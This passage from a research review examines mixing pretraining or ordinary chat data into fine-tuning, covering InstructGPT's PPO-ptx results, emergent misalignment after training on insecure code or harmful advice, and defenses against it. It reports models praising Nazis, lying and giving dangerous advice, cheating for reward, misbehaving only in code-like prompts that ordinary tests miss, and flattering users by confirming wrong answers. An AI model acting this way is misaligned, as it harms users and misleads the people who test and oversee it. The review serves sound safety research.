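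The pretraining term had no consistent effect on toxicity. Under the offensive instruction, it made the 6-billion-parameter model much more offensive and the largest model slightly less so. Both differences are too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, so their opposite signs suggest that chance differences between training runs matter too. PPO without the pretraining term was already far more offensive than GPT-3 under this instruction (0.427 against 0.285 at the largest size), so most of the extra toxicity came from following instructions better, not from the pretraining text.

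On TruthfulQA, PPO gave more true answers than PPO-ptx at every model size and with every prompt. Part of its lead came from declining to answer, which the benchmark counts as true. When the prompt contained only the instruction, 92.8% of the middle-sized PPO model's answers were true, but only 18.7% were both true and informative, compared with 35.0% for PPO-ptx. When the prompt also contained sample answers, PPO's share of answers that were both true and informative was 27 to 55 percentage points higher than PPO-ptx's.

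These results support the warning for truthfulness, but they barely support it for toxicity and don't support it for bias. They also compare only more rehearsal with less, because the supervised stage before both versions already included some.

### Bad text, document habits and old associations

It is unclear from the scores why the pretraining text made InstructGPT less truthful, and the right remedy depends on the cause. One possible cause is that the model relearned false claims from that text. If one in a thousand of the roughly 2 million pretraining examples in a PPO-ptx run repeated a popular myth, the model trained on about 2,000 such examples. If this is the cause, removing those examples from the mix should solve the problem.

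Pretraining documents could also do harm through their form, even if their content is harmless. Rehearsing them strengthens the pretrained model's habit of continuing a text instead of answering, while the reward trains it to answer well. This explains the TruthfulQA results at least as well as the idea that the model relearned myths. At every model size, PPO-ptx fell further behind when the prompt told the model how to answer, and further still when the prompt also included sample answers. If this is the cause, filtering the documents won't help, but rehearsing conversations might.

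This tendency to continue documents is probably not very strong, since Shi, Kou and Zhou found that chat models followed instructions much better after fine-tuning with document-like rehearsal text than after fine-tuning with no rehearsal.

InstructGPT's losses may also be due to limited capacity. The smallest model lost all of PPO's gain in truthfulness on plain questions, while the largest lost little of it. This would be expected if a small model has trouble predicting web text and scoring well with the reward model at the same time. In that case, a cleaner mix of the same size would be no better.

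A third concern is that keeping the pretraining objective preserves old associations even without any pretraining data. CLIP may have learned to recognize an object partly by its usual background, and fine-tuning with the same contrastive loss could leave that shortcut in place. *StarFT* found spurious correlations in FLYP models, which are fine-tuned this way. This doesn't show that the loss is responsible, because the models could also have learned the correlations from the typical backgrounds in ImageNet photos. A fair test would compare the FLYP model's shortcuts with those of the original CLIP and of a copy fine-tuned on the same photos with cross-entropy.

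InstructGPT's bias scores came back to within 0.01 of GPT-3's, which is clearer evidence that old associations can return. But PPO-ptx mixed in both the pretraining data and the pretraining objective, so we can't tell from these scores what the objective does by itself.

### How firmly pretrained behavior holds

Four later studies provide indirect evidence about the warning by examining how much of a model's pretrained behavior survives later training. None repeats the comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx on a current large model.

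Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared correcting a model throughout pretraining with correcting it only near the end. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, in separate experiments for three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as names and addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. In their best method, conditional training, a tag before each sentence marked it as good or bad, and they later generated text by starting with the "good" tag. The average toxicity score of unprompted text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with tags.

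To test late correction, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used the tags only for the remaining text. The total amount of training stayed the same. These were the results for personal information:

| Tags used during | Items per character | Roughly one item every |
|---|---|---|
| All of pretraining | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| The last half | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
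| The last tenth | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

Korbak and colleagues describe correction from the start as two to three times as effective as correction in the last tenth of training, though the ratio between these scores is only 1.8. Even a tenth of the training budget is much more than developers usually spend on fine-tuning. The paper cites other projects that used between 0.1% and 1.6%.

The gap was wider when the models were attacked with adversarial prompts. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write prompts to draw out bad output, and used the most successful ones as examples for the next round. In the experiment on personal information, the model trained with tags throughout needed ten rounds of attack to do as badly as a model corrected late in training did after one. The models' output was still getting worse after ten rounds, so no method made them safe.

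Behavior learned in ordinary pretraining thus survived a good deal of correction. But the late-corrected models also received less total feedback, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of early feedback from the benefit of more feedback.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a stronger claim, that aligned models tend to spring back toward their pretrained behavior when they train on something new. They treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data, and derive that a small amount of new data changes the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. In simplified form,

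$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\;\Delta_{\text{align}},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the change in how well the model fits it. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new training would disturb the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much.

The derivation assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, but real models train on them in sequence, and the latest data usually have the most influence. The formula also depends on an assumed distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues list as the theory's main limitation.

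Ji and colleagues found more direct evidence when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but ended up less safe after the unsafe training. Safety fell quickly at first and then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama versions pretrained on more tokens (2 to 3 trillion). The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

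But unsafe answers are not a sample of pretraining text, so a model that learns from them isn't necessarily returning to its pretrained state. Larger models may also just learn new data faster.

In another test, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones and vice versa. The training loss was lower for the later checkpoints in all 27 comparisons, though once by only 0.0002. This is consistent with a pull toward the pretrained model, but it could also mean that the earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers.

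If such a pull exists, mixing in pretraining text could strengthen it. Ji and colleagues didn't test this. Their second stage trained only on the opposing behavior, whereas PPO-ptx keeps rewarding good answers at every step, which counteracts the pull of the pretraining text.

The content of pretraining can also affect behavior after alignment training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these effects but did not remove them. A rehearsal mix full of stories about dangerous AI might therefore help preserve misaligned behavior, but rehearsal uses much less text than pretraining, so the effect could be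 far smaller.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used an artificial language to control exactly how much bad behavior a model learned in pretraining. Each prompt in this language is a sequence of steps from some subject area. Every task has two possible answers, such as the last step or the first, and the researchers labeled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They trained a small model, the size of GPT-2's smallest version, in three stages:

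1. Pretraining on both kinds of answer, with a misaligned share between 32.5% and 100%.
2. Fine-tuning on aligned answers in every task and subject area.
3. Fine-tuning on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area.

They then measured how much more often the model gave misaligned answers on the same task in other areas than it had after the second stage. On the hardest task, the increase was about 7 percentage points at the lowest misaligned share and 15 at the highest. On the easiest task, it was between 15 and 18 points whatever the share. The retrained area changed much less. The reported ratios imply that its rate of misaligned answers on the hardest task rose only from about 35% to 41%.

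The alignment stage therefore did not erase the influence of pretraining, at least on a task the model had learned poorly. But both answers are harmless symbols, and the old behavior spread because the model trained on it again. Askin and colleagues did not test whether training again on a mixture of both answers would also bring back the old behavior.

### Filtering, tagging and curating the rehearsed text

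Ouyang and colleagues suggested two improvements to their mix, filtering out toxic text and adding synthetic instructions, but tested neither. Korbak and colleagues' methods show how a developer could change the pretraining term itself. If $R(x)$ is an automatic score for text $x$, $t$ is the lowest acceptable score and $c(x)$ is a tag for good or bad text, the options are:

| Rehearsal data | Term to maximize |
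|---|---|
| Ordinary text | $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x)]$ |
| Filtered text | $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{R(x)>t\}\,\log \pi(x)]$ |
| Tagged text | $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(c(x),x)]$ |

Suppose 2% of sentences are offensive and the scorer catches nine in ten of them, with no false alarms. Removing the flagged sentences leaves text that is about 0.2% offensive. If the sentences are tagged instead, those marked "good" are also about 0.2% offensive, but the model still trains on the others and can learn to recognize them.

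Korbak and colleagues tested both methods in pretraining. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing bad output in each experiment, but it caused the largest loss of general ability in two of the three. Tagging gave the best overall trade-off and mostly matched ordinary pretraining on language benchmarks, though not on a coding test. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 later got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of its pretraining data, which suggests that developers need not tag everything.

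Filtering may have a smaller downside in rehearsal than in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues had a fixed set of documents, so when they discarded some, they had to train repeatedly on the rest. A developer who needs only a small sample of a large corpus can replace discarded documents with new ones from the same corpus.

But a filter removes only what its scorer detects. A toxicity filter would leave popular myths in the mix, even though InstructGPT's truthfulness scores are the ones that support the warning. It could also remove harmless text. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting text from under-represented groups, because of prejudicial correlations in the training data.

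The evidence on filtering and tagging during fine-tuning is limited. Korbak and colleagues applied both after ordinary pretraining, for the last half or last tenth of training. Tagging again worked well, though not as well as when it was used from the start. But these models trained only on pretraining text and had no new skill to learn, so the results don't show what effect filtered or tagged text would have when mixed with instructions or human feedback.

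It is also unclear whether rehearsing documents about well-behaved AI in fine-tuning would work. The drop from 45% to 9% that Tice and colleagues report came from using such documents in pretraining, where a model has much longer to learn from them. None of the studies in this section compares ordinary, filtered and tagged rehearsal text in the fine-tuning of a current large model, so they don't show how large the problem is at that scale or how much each remedy helps.

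Curated rehearsal has more support from actual fine-tuning, as long as the data come from a model that already behaves reasonably well. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with Qwen3-32B, the rehearsed answers came from the original model, which was more inclined to protect itself than the fine-tuned one, so rehearsing them could have brought that behavior back. But the new behavior wore away only when the researchers trained on such answers afterwards, without data to maintain it, and not when they mixed the answers in from the start.

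## Mixing in ordinary data to contain misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

With InstructGPT, the worry was that old data would bring back behavior that fine-tuning was meant to remove. Sometimes the fine-tuning data itself causes the bad behavior, and developers mix in ordinary data to keep that behavior from spreading. Most experiments with this method use chat data, so they rehearse what the model learned after pretraining, when it was trained to be an assistant.

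### From insecure code to bad behavior in general

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on coding requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

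Two control models did not become broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data openly requested it for purposes such as teaching. Training on insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the answers imply bad intentions.

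Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn only the narrow task, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. One explanation for this generalization is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and bad examples strengthen the villainous ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced internal features that control the misbehavior to web documents about villains and domination.

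Narrow fine-tuning may also cause misalignment partly by making a model forget what it learned in alignment training. Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that even harmless human-written data made GPT-4o mildly misaligned and incoherent after five to ten training steps. If forgetting is part of the cause, mixing examples of good behavior into the fine-tuning data should help.

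### Five defenses, four criteria

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) took the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. They wanted a defense that prevents broad misalignment, lets the model learn the narrow behavior in the customer's data, doesn't interfere with harmless tasks, and keeps answers coherent. The second criterion matters because some narrow misbehavior is fairly harmless, and a defense that blocks it may also block other unusual tasks.

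They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They tested five defenses:

- The KL penalty applies to the customer's own examples, with the original model as the reference.
- LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on those examples.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way. The direction is absent when people use the model.
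- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaves this instruction out afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes in harmless requests and answers from WildGuardMix, a general instruction dataset. In the main experiments, these added 5% to the training data.

A judge model scored answers to 24 open-ended questions for broad misalignment and answers to new questions from the training subject for narrow misalignment. Averaged over the four datasets, the rates in percent were:

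| Defense | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, the model's own answers | 1.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 |
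| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Random interleaving removed most of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behavior intact. The KL penalty removed slightly more of the broad misalignment but also nearly half of the narrow behavior. As in InstructGPT, the penalty applies to the answers the model is supposed to learn.

The KL penalty had mixed results on harmless tasks. One task was to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings. Across its three versions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy and random interleaving reached 29% to 38%, but the KL penalty reached no more than 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the KL penalty reached 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 40.9% for interleaving. The penalty therefore seems to do the most harm when the new task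 contradicts what the model already does confidently.

When a smaller Qwen model was trained with reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defense, to 87.7% with a KL penalty and to 91.3% with 5% interleaving. Persona-vector steering at the strength used in the main experiments lowered accuracy to 38.3%. These are averages of three runs, while the scores in the table come from one run per dataset.

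### Choosing examples by the perplexity gap

Adding more random examples reduced broad misalignment further but made the model's answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore selected examples that an aligned model predicts well and a misaligned one predicts badly. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, is the exponential of the average loss per token. They scored each request and answer $d$ by the relative gap in that loss:

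$$s_d = \frac{\overline{L}_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\overline{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several models that the researchers deliberately misaligned without using the customer's data. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model's loss on an answer is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.6, the score is about 0.6. An answer that both kinds of model predict equally well scores zero.

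Selecting which examples to mix in should help because an example limits drift only if drifting raises the loss on it. An example whose answer a misaligned model would also give contributes little. Thede and colleagues use the same reasoning to schedule rehearsal of old text, but they measure the rise in loss during training, whereas Kaczér and colleagues estimate it beforehand.

Selecting examples by perplexity gap alone did no better than random selection: broad misalignment averaged 2.3%, about the same as with random examples. Misaligned models often comply with harmful requests, so refusals dominated the top of the ranking. Misalignment fell to 1.0% only after the researchers filtered out refusals by removing answers whose first ten words included terms such as "sorry" or "cannot".

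The advantage was also less clear in a model with 32 billion parameters. Its broad misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defense, 5.2% with random examples, 4.5% with selected ones and 11.3% with selected examples that included refusals. The selected examples beat random ones on only two of the four datasets, though they did substantially better when the researchers added 50% instead of 5%. The claim that selection works best overall therefore depends mainly on results from the smaller model. It also depends on counting all four criteria, because persona-vector steering left less broad misalignment at both sizes.

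The method adds little enough computation to be practical for a company that fine-tunes many models. The company has to score the candidate examples only once, and each training run then takes about 5% longer.

### When ordinary data helps little

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, got a much worse result from mixing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and mixed in about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The added examples did not improve general alignment, which fell slightly. Weighting these examples more heavily in the loss improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behavior. Every method they tried had some trade-off of this kind.

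The variety of the mixed-in data may explain part of the disagreement, since Azarbal and colleagues found that a more diverse safety dataset worked better than their first one. The amount of data can't explain it, because 5% of 5,400 examples is only 270. The two groups also measured misalignment differently. Azarbal and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80 out of 100, while Kaczér and colleagues counted only answers below 30. A mix that prevents shocking answers but leaves mildly bad ones would look effective only by Kaczér and colleagues' standard.

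A third result is harder to reconcile with Kaczér and colleagues' findings because both use a cutoff of 30. In the appendix to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) mixed conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, into harmful financial, medical or sports advice. This reduced misalignment slightly at best. The subject of the advice mattered much more. Financial advice caused the most misalignment and medical advice the least.

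Azarbal and colleagues also found the opposite ranking of the KL penalty and mixing. A KL penalty was among the methods with the best trade-off between general alignment and learning the medical behavior, probably because they computed the penalty on the 300 good examples, so it didn't directly oppose the medical training. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* likewise describes models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, after training with a KL penalty meant to preserve behavior in other domains. As with InstructGPT, the text used to compute the penalty seems to matter more than the penalty itself.

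Azarbal and colleagues found in a small experiment that adding a few examples can give only limited protection. They taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to name a color given a point and a word, with words from seven categories such as foods, animals and positive emotions. They then trained it with the colors reversed for positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored the right answers for that word but not for the rest of its category. Random strings were an exception, since adding even one restored much of the lost accuracy. Negative emotions were the hardest category to protect, perhaps because the model treats them as similar to positive ones.

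Mixing in general safety data can also fail when nothing is wrong with the fine-tuning data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing things such as research data. The models then gave similar advice about people's private data. Their rate of misaligned answers on privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, while their rate on the usual test questions for emergent misalignment stayed below 1%.

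Adding 500 to 4,000 safe answers from a general dataset did not reliably reduce the privacy problem, even when they outnumbered the fine-tuning examples four to one. Adding good answers to privacy questions reduced it substantially. To choose such answers, a developer would have to know which subject was at risk, and general alignment tests would probably not reveal which subject that is.

### Misbehavior that ordinary tests miss

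Dubiński and colleagues raise a more serious objection to mixing. They found that a model trained on a mixture can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat, with GPT-4.1 writing the chat answers. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. The researchers also asked the same questions with an instruction to answer in a code-like format. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Each figure averages at least three training runs.

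The format itself was not the cause, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction. GPT-4.1 was trained on ordinary answers it had written itself, so a mismatch with the model's own style can't explain the result either. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, with both insecure code and bad security advice.

A simple calculation suggests why dilution has so little effect here. Suppose a share $m$ of the training examples shows bad behavior, always in code, and the rest shows good behavior in chat. A model that behaves badly with the same probability $q$ everywhere has an average loss of

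$$-m\ln q-(1-m)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=m$. With $m=0.2$, the lowest loss is 0.50. A model that behaves badly in code and well in chat can bring the loss to zero. Mixing therefore rewards the model for telling the two contexts apart, and the chat examples do nothing to discourage bad behavior in code. This fits GPT-4o's results, where increasing the insecure share from 20% to 90% raised the rate under the code-like format by less than three points.

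Mixing in good examples that closely resembled the bad ones did not eliminate misalignment. In another experiment, researchers trained models on recipes that were all safe except those for one kind of dish, which contained a poisonous ingredient. With 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on TruthfulQA. When the researchers reworded the questions to touch on the subject of the harmful recipes, the rates of misaligned answers for three examples were between 1.4% and 8.7%. These questions were not about cooking, so the model had learned more than to write bad recipes.

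Training on ordinary chat after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 0.41% with the code-like format and close to zero without it. De la Fuente and Conmy saw the same difference with a behavior they wanted to keep. Mixing tends to preserve whatever the model learns from the narrow data. The comparison isn't exact, because the amount of ordinary data may have differed between the two experiments. The main results also don't show whether the model still wrote insecure code.

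Later alignment training does not always remove misalignment so thoroughly. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat for reward in a realistic training pipeline. After training on human feedback, the models no longer showed the resulting misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

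Selecting examples by the perplexity gap might still do better than an ordinary mix. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this selection method is a form of data mixing, but their main experiments don't test it. Kaczér and colleagues' models may have the same problem, because they gave bad answers in the training subject as often as models trained without a defense. Asking them general questions in prompts that resemble each bad dataset would show whether they do.

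Developers who don't know that their data contain bad examples are unlikely to think of the right prompts. Minder and colleagues' main method might help them because it doesn't need such prompts. It feeds unrelated web text to the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the activations. An AI agent given this comparison identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. But mixing in unrelated data also weakened the differences in activations, so it can make a bad dataset harder to detect.

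Stopping training early is another option. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases this completely avoided emergent misalignment while preserving more than 90% of performance on the new task. It didn't work for harmful medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and developed together with the skill. Adversarial prompts could bring back some misalignment in models whose training was stopped early, but only about as often as in models trained on secure code.

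### Chat data and pretraining text

These results don't show whether mixing in pretraining text would limit emergent misalignment. A chat example shows the model how a good assistant answers, so training on it directly counters a change in the assistant's behavior. A web page shows no assistant, so rehearsing it could preserve general language ability while the model's answers to users get worse, as Shi, Kou and Zhou's results suggest.

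Minder and colleagues mixed web text from C4 into fine-tuning to study how models learn false facts. They trained three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples greatly weakened the traces of fine-tuning in the activations. This also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well. Web text can therefore limit some side effects of narrow fine-tuning, but this experiment didn't measure misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues suggest selecting useful examples from a large pretraining corpus as a next step.

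### No direct test on goal misgeneralization

A search of the literature found no experiment testing whether rehearsing pretraining data prevents goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers have proposed other remedies. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data and monitoring after deployment, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model.

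The closest experiment is another by Azarbal and colleagues, who trained a small Gemma chat model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so checking the answer and agreeing with the user fitted the data equally well. Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on a related operation absent from the data. It also made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This tendency carried over to questions about medicine and capital cities, though less strongly than to other mathematics.

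The researchers then added examples in which the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples gave promising results, but the best trade-off came from removing the part of each update along the gradient on the corrections. Results varied widely across six training runs, so this ranking is uncertain. When the researchers compared corrections on different subjects, only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems.

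Unlike rehearsal, corrections show the model the intended behavior in a case where the two goals conflict. This is in effect what Shah and colleagues recommend when they advise using varied data. Pretraining text would help only if it made the model more likely to infer that it should check answers. Researchers could test this on the dataset that Azarbal and colleagues released by replacing the corrections with general web text and counting how often the model still agrees with a wrong answer.
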